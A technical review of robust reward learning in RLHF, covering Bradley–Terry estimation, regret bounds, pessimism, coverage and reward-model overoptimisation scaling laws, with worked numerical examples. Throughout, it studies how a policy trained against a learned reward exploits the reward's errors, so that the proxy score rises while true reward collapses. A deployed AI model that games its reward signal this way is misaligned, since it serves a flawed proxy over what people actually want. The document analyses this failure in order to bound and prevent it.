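# Robust reward learning before policy optimisation: guarantees under function approximation and misspecification

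## Learning a reward, then a policy, and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on human judgements. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that assigns a score to each prompt-response pair. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

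The learned reward is only an estimate of what people want, and a model trained to maximise it can exploit its errors. Robust reward learning is the study of how much harm those errors do and how to limit it. Much of the field consists of theorems that bound, under stated assumptions, how far the trained model can fall short of the best one.

### From comparisons to a policy

In this literature a language model is a policy π: a rule that gives, for each prompt x, a probability distribution over responses y. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a supervised fine-tuned model. There is also a true reward r*(x, y), which nobody observes. The usual link between the true reward and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, under which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

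P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward model r̂ in the chosen class that makes the observed comparisons most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the logistic loss, the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the preferred response. Only differences in reward enter the formula. As Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out, comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

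Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy generates A 48% of the time, B 50% and C 2%, and the labelled pairs contain them in about those proportions: 100 comparisons of A with B, and four of C with B. A wins 73 of its 100, close to what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. C is no better than B but happens to win three of its four, an outcome with probability 1/4. With B's score fixed at zero, the MLE gives A a score of log(73/27) ≈ 0.99 and C a score of log 3 ≈ 1.10, so the reward model ranks C first even though its true reward is 0.

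A policy that simply maximises this reward always answers C and earns a true reward of 0. Most developers add KL regularisation, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the reference policy, and maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The maximiser has a closed form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. (Some methods use this formula to fit the policy to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model.) A smaller β means stronger optimisation. In the example it gives these policies:

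| Penalty β | Probability of A | of B | of C | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks near β = 0.2 and then collapses, while the learned reward keeps rising. The stage after the peak is called overoptimisation. A developer sees only the learned reward and cannot tell from that column where the true reward peaks.

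### Regret and its two parts

Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy and Ĵ(π) for its average learned reward. The regret of the learned policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is a comparison policy. Usually π* is the best policy, but it need not be: Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, state their results for any comparison policy. Adding and subtracting the learned values gives

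J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. So regret is at most the amount by which the reward model underestimates the comparison policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the learned policy. In the unpenalised example, the underestimate of A is about 0.005 and the overestimate of C is 1.10. The middle bracket subtracts 0.10, leaving the true regret of 1.

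The argument for this identity also works with KL regularisation if regret refers to the penalised objective, since the penalty cancels inside each outer bracket. A constant error in the reward is harmless because it raises one outer bracket and lowers the other by the same amount. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the equivalent observation that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks all outputs correctly.

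*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves a version of the decomposition for multi-step decisions and explains why the overestimate is the dangerous part. The comparison policy does not depend on the data, so its error averages to zero if the estimates are unbiased. The learned policy depends on the same data as the errors, and maximisation tends to pick responses whose estimates are too high because of noise. Suppose a hundred options all have true value zero and each has a single noisy measurement with standard deviation one. Every estimate is unbiased, yet the highest is about 2.5 on average, and a greedy policy takes that option. Uneven data make this worse. If one option has a single measurement and the others have thousands each, it can win simply because its estimate is much noisier.

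The standard response is pessimism, which means judging each policy by a low but plausible estimate of its reward. If Ĵ(π) is below J(π) for every policy, the overestimate cannot be positive, and regret is at most J(π*) − Ĵ(π*). Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, draw the general lesson that regret is then bounded by how much the learner underestimates the comparison policy. In the example, scores two standard errors below the MLE are roughly 0.54 for A and −1.2 for C, so the pessimistic choice is A.

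### Which errors more data can cure

The mistake about C came from having too little data. With a hundred times as many comparisons in the same proportions, 400 would be between C and B, and C's estimated score would usually lie within 0.2 of zero. Such error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent observations. The kind of observation also matters. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the error in estimating a policy's value from sampled prompts and responses, and in that bound even unlimited responses per prompt do not make up for too few prompts.

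Data from the wrong distribution are a different problem. C needed a hundred times more data only because the reference policy so rarely writes it. If the policy never wrote C, no comparison would involve it, and its score would stay arbitrary however many labels the developer collected. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret by two quantities that separate these cases. One is the reward's error on the labelled distribution, which shrinks as labels accumulate, and the other is a coverage factor, which can be arbitrarily large. The paper's remedy is to choose more carefully which responses to label.

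Misspecification is the failure of a modelling assumption, and more data of the same kind do not repair it. Suppose A, B and C are 200, 100 and 400 words long, and the developer fits a reward that is linear in length. Most comparisons show the longer response A beating B, so the fitted slope is positive. With unlimited comparisons in the same proportions, the MLE converges to about 0.76 per hundred words, which puts C 2.3 above B and A only 0.76 above B. The reward model still ranks C first, even though the data include C. The Bradley–Terry model can also fail, for instance when annotators' choices do not follow any single reward.

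### Coverage, realisability and the shape of a bound

The coverage coefficient puts a number on how well the data represent a policy's responses. When the data come from the reference policy, a common definition is

C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π.

Larger is worse. Always answering A has a coefficient of 1/0.48 ≈ 2.1, and always answering C has 1/0.02 = 50. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the data distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

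|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √C(π) · ε,

which Tang and colleagues prove in this form for RLHF. In the original example ε is only 0.16. For A the inequality allows a value error of up to 0.22, far more than the actual 0.005. For C it allows 1.10, which is the actual overestimate. So a reward model can look accurate on held-out comparisons and be badly wrong about the policy it produces. Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into a factor for the shift in prompts and a factor for the shift in responses, since deployment can change both.

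Huang and colleagues show that no algorithm working from a fixed reward model can avoid this dependence on coverage in the worst case. If the reward model has error ε, then for any such algorithm and any attainable coverage level C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the algorithm's regret is at least ¼ · √C · ε. For language models, C can be enormous. If a new policy makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the probability ratio for the whole response is about 190 million. Jiang and Xie call the general form of this growth the curse of horizon.

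Realisability is the assumption that the true reward belongs to the class being fitted: r* ∈ F. If it holds, ε shrinks towards zero as n grows, at a rate set by the complexity of the class. For a finite class the complexity is log|F|, and for a class with d free parameters it is roughly d. If realisability fails, ε levels off at a positive value, the approximation error. Most guarantees in this field therefore have the shape

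regret ≲ coverage × √(complexity / n) + approximation error,

where "≲" hides constants and "coverage" usually stands for √C. For a million candidate rewards, 95% confidence and n = 10,000, the statistical part is about 0.06 when C is 2 and 0.29 when C is 50. Four times the data halves either figure. These numbers are good for comparing situations with each other. They are not forecasts, because the hidden constants can be large.

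How useful such a bound is depends on which policy's coverage appears in it and whether the approximation error is also multiplied by a coverage factor. In the results that Jiang and Xie survey, the bound for plain maximisation depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, because maximisation might overestimate any of them. The bound for pessimistic methods depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy. The short formula tends to hide the factor on the approximation error, but the Cauchy–Schwarz step multiplies all of ε, including the part that no amount of data can remove. In the length example, a misfit of 0.36 on the data becomes an overestimate of 2.3 for C.

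### The overoptimisation curve, 2022 and 2026

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the rise and fall in the table above. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

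d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

with coefficients a and b that depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The team chose that formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed or softened the fall in gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, ending the climb sooner but giving no more gold reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. They also show that independent Gaussian noise in the proxy cannot cause a fall by itself, because the gold reward would still rise with the proxy, only more slowly. They attribute the fall mostly to errors that grow as the policy leaves the training distribution,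 which is the coverage problem again. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Not every imperfect proxy produces this curve. Wahi describes work in which the true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

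Gao's team found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation s, a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt, and the learner sees M comparisons. A policy within an average KL divergence K of the reference policy can then gain at most

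s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A KL divergence of K can raise the mean of a Gaussian reward with standard deviation s by at most s√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the best of 2pM Gaussian draws lies about s√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. A construction achieves a gain of the same order, so the KL budget should grow like log(pM), which is only about 2.3 more nats for ten times as much data.

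A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The team recorded the peak gold reward for each amount of data, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to √(log M) to tell which fits better. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better when labels were noiseless. Label noise that reversed about a third of the preferences made the fit somewhat worse. The results are strong evidence of very slow growth but weaker evidence for the exact square root.

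The fits test the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on budgets rests mainly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted responses sampled from the reference policy instead of training a policy. The theorem gives a ceiling on the gain but does not explain the fall. Its proxy is the conditional mean of the true reward given the comparisons, so on average it does not overestimate any policy. Reward models trained in practice lack this property. Because the rewards are independent, comparing two responses also gives the learner no information about a third. Reward classes with shared features can generalise to other responses, provided the features are the right ones.

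## Linear rewards and the pessimistic maximum-likelihood estimate

The simplest reward class with shared features is linear. A linear reward is the inner product of known features and an unknown weight vector,

r_θ(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩,

where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ holds one weight for each. In a language model, φ usually comes from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, and the theory treats it as fixed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved the standard guarantee for this class. Their method fits the weights by maximum likelihood, works out which other weights are still plausible, and picks the policy whose lowest plausible reward is highest. They also built a small example in which plain maximisation of the fitted reward keeps failing,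 however many comparisons the developer collects.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

Let zᵢ be the features of the first response in comparison i minus the features of the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the first response with probability σ(⟨θ*, zᵢ⟩), where θ* is the true weight vector. Fitting the reward is therefore ordinary logistic regression with the differences zᵢ as inputs. Zhu and colleagues assume realisability, feature vectors of length at most L, and that θ* has length at most B and entries that sum to zero. The MLE θ̂ minimises the average logistic loss over weight vectors that meet the same length and sum constraints as θ*.

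How accurate θ̂ is depends on which differences occur in the data. The covariance matrix of the feature differences records this:

Σ = (1/n)(z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ).

If the estimate has error Δ = θ̂ − θ*, then ΔᵀΣΔ is the average of ⟨Δ, zᵢ⟩² over the data, which is the mean squared error of the predicted reward differences. Its square root is the norm ‖Δ‖_Σ. An error in a direction orthogonal to every zᵢ adds nothing to this norm, so ‖Δ‖_Σ can be tiny even when some of the weights are badly wrong.

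The error bound holds in this norm, with a small multiple of the identity matrix added to Σ. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ ρ, where ρ = C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

C is a universal constant that the authors do not compute. The term λI makes the matrix invertible when some direction has no data, at the price of the extra λB². The remaining constant, γ, is the smallest curvature of the logistic loss over the possible reward differences:

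γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

(The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents. The proof needs 2LB, because two feature vectors of length L can be 2L apart. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, restate the lemma with the right exponent.)

The proof compares the loss at θ̂ with the loss at θ*. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ*, and let g be the gradient at θ*. The second derivative of the loss is at least γΣ everywhere, so moving from θ* to θ̂ changes the loss by at least ⟨g, Δ⟩ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ. Since θ̂ minimises the loss, this change cannot be positive, so ⟨g, Δ⟩ is at most −(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ. The gradient g comes entirely from label noise. It is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and ‖g‖²_{Σ⁻¹} is at most d/(4n) on average. With λ = 0, the average error ‖Δ‖_Σ is then at most √(d/n)/γ. The lemma includes a log(1/δ) term because its bound holds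 with high probability, not just on average.

### What a wide reward range costs

The curvature γ shrinks exponentially as the reward range grows. The bound depends on n through γ²n, so each extra unit of reward difference multiplies the required data by about e² ≈ 7.4.

| Largest reward difference (2LB) | How often the better response then wins | γ | Comparisons needed, relative to the first row |
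|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 35 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5.3 million |

Some of this factor reflects a real loss of information. If one response beats another 99.995% of the time, nearly every label is the same, so the labels can barely distinguish a reward difference of 10 from one of 12. The information in one such comparison falls like e^(−R) for a reward difference R. But the lemma applies a factor of e^(2R) to every pair, including close ones. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a sharper confidence set whose radius grows with 1/√γ instead of 1/γ. Sets built from the actual second derivative of the loss would adapt to each pair, but they take more computation to update as data arrive.

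A learner that can choose its comparisons can also avoid a data requirement exponential in the reward range. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an online algorithm that does this, which earlier researchers had conjectured to be impossible. The algorithm does not help with a fixed dataset of lopsided pairs. The exponential factor is larger when annotators compare whole sequences of H decisions, because the reward range grows with H and the exponent in Zhu and colleagues' bound becomes 2HLB.

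### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

The method's uncertainty set is a confidence ellipsoid, the set of weight vectors within distance ρ of θ̂ in the (Σ + λI)-norm. It contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ, and it is narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and wide in the others.

Let φ(π) be the average feature vector of a policy over prompts and responses, and let v be a fixed reference vector, whose purpose will become clear shortly. The pessimistic value of π is the lowest value of ⟨θ, φ(π) − v⟩ over the ellipsoid. The lowest value of a linear function over an ellipsoid has a closed form:

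Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − v⟩ − ρ · w(φ(π) − v), where w(u) = √(uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u).

The first term is the fitted reward, and the second is a penalty that grows as the data cover the direction u less well. (The formula ignores the limit B on the length of θ, but it is still a valid lower bound because enforcing the limit could only raise the minimum.) The pessimistic MLE is the policy that maximises Ĵ.

Suppose annotators compared response M with a baseline 100 times and response F with the same baseline 4 times. The fitted rewards relative to the baseline are 1.0 for M and 1.3 for F. Let M have features (1, 0), F have features (0, 1) and the baseline have features (0, 0), with v = (0, 0) and λ = 0. With n = 104, the diagonal entries of Σ are 100/104 and 4/104. If the radius is 1/√104, the penalty for a response with m comparisons is 1/√m, which is 0.1 for M and 0.5 for F. The pessimistic values are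 therefore 0.9 for M and 0.8 for F, so the method picks M, whereas maximising the fitted reward would pick F.

The outcome depends on the radius. With a radius of c/√n, M overtakes F once c exceeds 0.75. The lemma gives a much larger value, c ≈ 21, for two features, 95% confidence, reward differences of up to 2 and C = 1. The pessimistic values are then −1.1 for M and −9.3 for F, so the baseline wins with a value of 0. M would need about 450 comparisons to beat it. In practice a developer would have to tune c, and the theorem does not cover a tuned value smaller than its own.

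### Only reward differences are identified

The reference vector v is included because comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so its weight adds the same amount to both rewards and comparisons cannot determine it. With v = 0, the first response has a width w of about 10 when λ = 0.01, and the width grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Almost all of the penalty then comes from a weight that does not affect the choice. With v = (1, 0), the shared feature cancels and the width is below 1.

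For a given θ, subtracting v lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. That amount varies across the θs in the ellipsoid, so the choice of v can change the pessimistic policy. If v is the feature vector of F in the example above, F has a value of 0 with no penalty, while M has a value of −0.3 − √(1/100 + 1/4) ≈ −0.81. The method therefore picks F, and v in effect defines the safe option. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025), which also covers corrupted and private labels, subtracts the average features of a reference policy.

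The same shift matters if a developer wants to enforce a minimum reward. Latham and Moharrami study policies that serve one group subject to a floor on another group's average reward. Shifting the second group's reward moves its average relative to the floor, so an absolute floor needs a calibrated zero point, which comparisons alone cannot supply. The developer can avoid needing a zero point by instead requiring a minimum improvement over the reference policy.

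### The guarantee

With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic MLE π̂ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²) · w(φ(π*) − v).

Here n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, γ the smallest curvature and B the limit on the length of θ*. If Σ is invertible, λ can be zero. Otherwise, setting λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) makes the two terms under the root equal, so the root is only √2 times as large as it would be with the first term alone. The last factor, w(φ(π*) − v), measures how well the data cover the comparison policy π*, which can be any policy.

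The proof follows the general argument for pessimism. If the ellipsoid contains θ*, the pessimistic value of each policy is at most its true value (both measured relative to v), so regret is at most the underestimate of π*. The true weight vector lies within one radius of θ̂, and so does the weight vector that gives π* its lowest value, hence the factor of 2. (The printed theorem omits it, which is harmless because C is unspecified.)

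The penalty applies to a policy's average features, so errors that cancel between prompts do not increase it. Latham and Moharrami point out that this is sharper than bounding the error of each response separately. It requires exact averages over the prompt distribution. If the developer has only a sample of prompts, the sampling error needs its own analysis.

At realistic sizes the bound is often vacuous. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons, reward differences of up to 4, C = 1 and a coverage factor of 1, the bound is about 23, although regret cannot exceed 4. The bound drops below 4 only after more than three million comparisons.

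Still, no method can much improve the bound's dependence on d, n and coverage. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the coverage factor of the best policy can be as large as Λ, then every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem. The problems in their proof have d/3 prompts. At each prompt, a rarely compared response is either slightly better or slightly worse than a frequently compared one, and there are too few data to tell which. Rewards in these problems have a bounded range, so the lower bound does not show that the exponential factor 1/γ is necessary.

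The analysis extends to rankings of K responses. The reward model for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, was trained by splitting each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treating these as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that both this method and maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking work. The whole-ranking estimate is more precise for large samples, but their finite-sample bound for it is worse by a factor of K², which they attribute to a loose proof.

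### A case where plain maximisation keeps failing

The counterexample has one prompt with four responses. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero. Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 a total of n − 1 times, and responses 2 and 3 once.

The feature difference between responses 1 and 2 is (0, 1), so the many comparisons between them measure the second weight. Only one label measures the first weight, because responses 2 and 3 differ by (1, 0) and are compared once. Response 2's true reward is 1.0 lower than response 3's, but it still wins that comparison with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If it wins, the likelihood increases with the first weight, so the maximum-likelihood estimate sets that weight to the largest value the length limit B = 2 allows, about 1.36. The table shows the result for n =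 10,000, with the second weight at its true value and a radius of 3/√n.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Plain maximisation picks response 1 and loses 1.0 compared with response 4. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do not help. Whenever the fitted first weight is positive, response 1 scores above response 4 and response 2 scores above response 3, whatever the second weight is. The expected regret is therefore above 0.26 for every n > 1. Zhu and colleagues state a weaker bound of 0.1 because their proof also requires the second weight to be accurate, which they give a probability of at least one half once n exceeds 500.

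The pessimistic policy picks response 4, although no annotator saw it. Response 4's features equal those of response 1 minus those of response 2, so the many comparisons of that pair measure its reward relative to response 3. The width for response 4 is √(n/(n − 1)), which is close to 1. (The appendix prints n/(n − 1), without the root.) With few comparisons, however, the penalty on response 4 exceeds its fitted reward, and the method falls back on response 3, which loses only 0.1 in reward. At a radius of 3/√n, the method typically stops falling back on response 3 after about 900 comparisons.

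The failure depends on a design that changes with n, since the second pair gets one comparison however large the dataset is. If that pair got a fixed share of the comparisons, plain maximisation would eventually succeed. Zhou and colleagues bound the regret of plain maximisation by 2‖θ̂ − θ*‖ in the Euclidean norm. When λ = 0, this is at most 2ρ divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. In the counterexample, the smallest eigenvalue among the two informative features is 1/n, which exactly offsets the shrinking radius. The pessimistic MLE needs good data only in the direction of the comparison policy.

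### What KL regularisation changes

The counterexample also assumes that the policy simply maximises the fitted reward, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their paper that practitioners use the reward to fine-tune an existing policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability, so it cannot concentrate on a response that the reference policy almost never writes. The paper proves that using the MLE without pessimism then comes within ε of the best penalised objective after a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, compared with the usual 1/ε² without a KL penalty. In its simulations, the MLE without pessimism performed about as well as more elaborate methods.

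This is consistent with the counterexample because the two results measure regret differently. Suppose the comparisons above came from the reference policy, so that it almost always generates response 1 or 2, generates response 3 about once in n samples, and never generates response 4. For a fixed β and large n, the best penalised policy also generates response 1 or 2 almost always. The learned policy can match it closely and still have a true reward of about −0.9.

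A weak penalty also weakens the guarantee. Wu and colleagues' bound for online learning contains the factor e^(1/β), which grows from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) uses pessimism in a multi-step version of the problem to avoid an explicit exponential dependence, and reports that extra structure can sometimes remove the need for pessimism. Because the best penalised policy is random, the data must cover several responses to each prompt, and the paper's bound grows with the number of available actions.

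### Coverage in feature space

The width w(φ(π*) − v) depends on the particular dataset. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a property of the policies, the relative condition number:

κ(π) = the maximum over u of E[⟨u, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)⟩²] / E[⟨u, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)⟩²].

In the numerator, y comes from π and y′ from the reference policy. In the denominator, both responses come from the reference policy, which here also generated the data. Each vector u is a possible error in the weights. The ratio compares how much harm such an error does when the policy moves from the reference to π with how easily it can be detected in the data, and κ is the largest value of this ratio.

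To get from κ to a regret bound, take v to be the average features of the reference policy. The squared width of the average feature difference is at most the average squared width of the individual differences. Changing from the distribution of π to that of the data multiplies this average by at most κ, a step that *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) uses in the same way for imitation learning. On the data distribution itself, the average squared width is at most d. With λ at least of order (d/n) · log(n/δ), Zhou and colleagues obtain

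J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2√3 · ρ · √(d · κ(π)).

The factor of √3 comes from replacing the sample covariance with its expected value. The coverage condition is now simpler, but regret scales with d instead of √d because ρ itself grows like √d.

If π never makes a response more than K times as likely as the reference policy does, κ(π) is at most K. It can be far smaller because responses share features. In the earlier example of a reward that is linear in length, the policy that always answers C has a κ of 8.7 and a coverage coefficient of 50. The policy that always answers A has a κ of 0.79 and a coverage coefficient of 2.1.

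The saving depends on the assumption that the reward is linear, but in that example the true reward is not linear in length. As comparisons accumulate, the confidence ellipsoid shrinks around the wrong slope, the penalty vanishes, and the pessimistic policy picks C.

### Where the proof uses linearity

Linearity makes the logistic loss convex in θ, so a standard solver can find the MLE. It also gives the second derivative the same lower bound, γΣ, at every θ, so a small excess loss implies a small error in the weights.

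The ellipsoid also depends on the reward being linear. In the linear case, the matrix Σ involves only the features of the compared responses, so a developer can compute it before seeing any labels. With a nonlinear reward, the gradient of the reward replaces φ and changes with θ, so no single matrix describes the uncertainty at every plausible weight vector.

The penalty has a closed form because a policy's value is linear in θ. The penalised value is also a concave function of the policy's response probabilities, so maximising it over all randomised policies is a convex problem. For unrestricted text, though, the averages in φ(π) are taken over an enormous set of responses. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network, and point to heuristic substitutes, including regularisation that keeps the policy near the original one.

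They tried to extend the error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards. If the second derivative of the reward with respect to θ can be as large as α₂, the quantity under the square root gains a term proportional to α₂ that does not shrink as n grows. The true weights still minimise the expected loss, but the bound no longer shows that the estimate approaches them, even with unlimited data. Freezing a network and fitting only its last layer restores the linear form, but Latham and Moharrami warn that this does not make the true reward linear in the frozen features.

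## Guarantees for general reward classes

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines the set of plausible rewards by likelihood instead of as an ellipsoid, so the definition applies to any reward class, including neural networks. Its regret bound has the same form as the bound for linear rewards, with a more general measure of complexity in place of the number of features. However, the policy step is computationally hard in general.

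### Keeping every reward that fits almost as well

The method starts with the MLE r̂ in the chosen class F. It then keeps every reward whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the best:

R = { r ∈ F : loglik(r) ≥ loglik(r̂) − ζ }.

The learned policy is the one with the best worst case over this uncertainty set:

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r ∈ R of ( E_π[r] − E_ν[r] ).

Here ν is a fixed distribution over responses. Subtracting the expected reward under ν serves the same purpose as the vector v in the linear case. Zhan and colleagues recommend setting ν to the distribution that generated one of the two responses in each comparison.

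In the opening example, A won 73 of 100 comparisons with B, and C won three of four. With B's score fixed at zero and ζ = 3 (the usual 95% threshold for two free scores), the lowest plausible score is 0.46 for A and −1.48 for C, so A is the best single response in the worst case. Answering C instead about 5% of the time raises the worst-case score slightly, to 0.48, because no reward in the set gives both A and C their lowest scores.

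For a finite class F, ζ = log(|F|/δ) is large enough for the set to contain the true reward r* with probability at least 1 − δ. For any wrong reward r fixed before seeing the labels, the probability of the labels under r divided by their probability under r* has an expected value of 1. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds |F|/δ with probability at most δ/|F|. Summing over the class, the probability that the ratio exceeds |F|/δ for any reward, including the MLE, is at most δ. For a million candidates and 95% confidence, ζ ≈ 16.8, so the method discards a reward only if the labels are more than 20 million times as probable under the MLE as under that reward.

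This threshold is cautious. If the million candidates form a fine grid of scores for A and C, A's lowest plausible score drops to −0.23 and the method falls back on B. At the same win rate, A would need about 150 comparisons to beat B. The ellipsoid needed about 450 in a similar example, partly because its radius contains the curvature factor 1/γ. The likelihood threshold does not contain γ, which enters only when the proof converts preference probabilities into rewards.

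### Bracketing numbers and the bound

For an infinite class, the bracketing number N(ε) replaces the number of rewards. An ε-bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, whose differences over the two possible labels sum to at most ε for every pair of responses. A reward lies in the bracket if its preference probabilities lie between the two functions, and N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain every reward in F. The Markov argument then applies to the upper functions. With ε = 1/n, their values over the two labels can sum to 1 + 1/n instead of 1, but over n comparisons this inflates the expected ratio by at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e.

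With ζ of order log(N(1/n)/δ), Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ C_F(π) · (1/γ) · √(c · log(N(1/n)/δ) / n)

for any comparison policy π. The constant c is universal and unspecified. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then 1/γ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R). The proof first shows that every reward in the set predicts nearly the right preference probabilities on the data. Because the logistic function has a slope of at least γ over the possible reward differences, the reward differences are then nearly right too. The coverage coefficient C_F carries this accuracy over to the comparison policy. The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model (or another known increasing link), bounded rewards and realisability.

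For a finite class, N(ε) is at most |F|, since each reward's probabilities form a bracket of width zero. With a million candidate rewards, n = 10,000, R = 1 and c = 1, the bound is 0.21 · C_F(π). With a billion candidates, it rises only to 0.25 · C_F(π).

For a linear class with d features of length at most L and weights of length at most B, two weight vectors a distance ε apart give preference probabilities at most Lε/2 apart. A ball of radius B in d dimensions can be covered by at most (1 + 2B/ε)^d balls of radius ε, so log N(1/n) is of order d · log(BLn). The resulting bound has the linear rate with an extra logarithm. In the earlier case of 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, it is about 40, compared with the vacuous bound of 23 from the ellipsoid. For a smooth neural network, the same covering argument gives a log N(1/n) of roughly the number of parameters times a logarithm. With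 a billion trained parameters, the bound is vacuous at any realistic number of comparisons.

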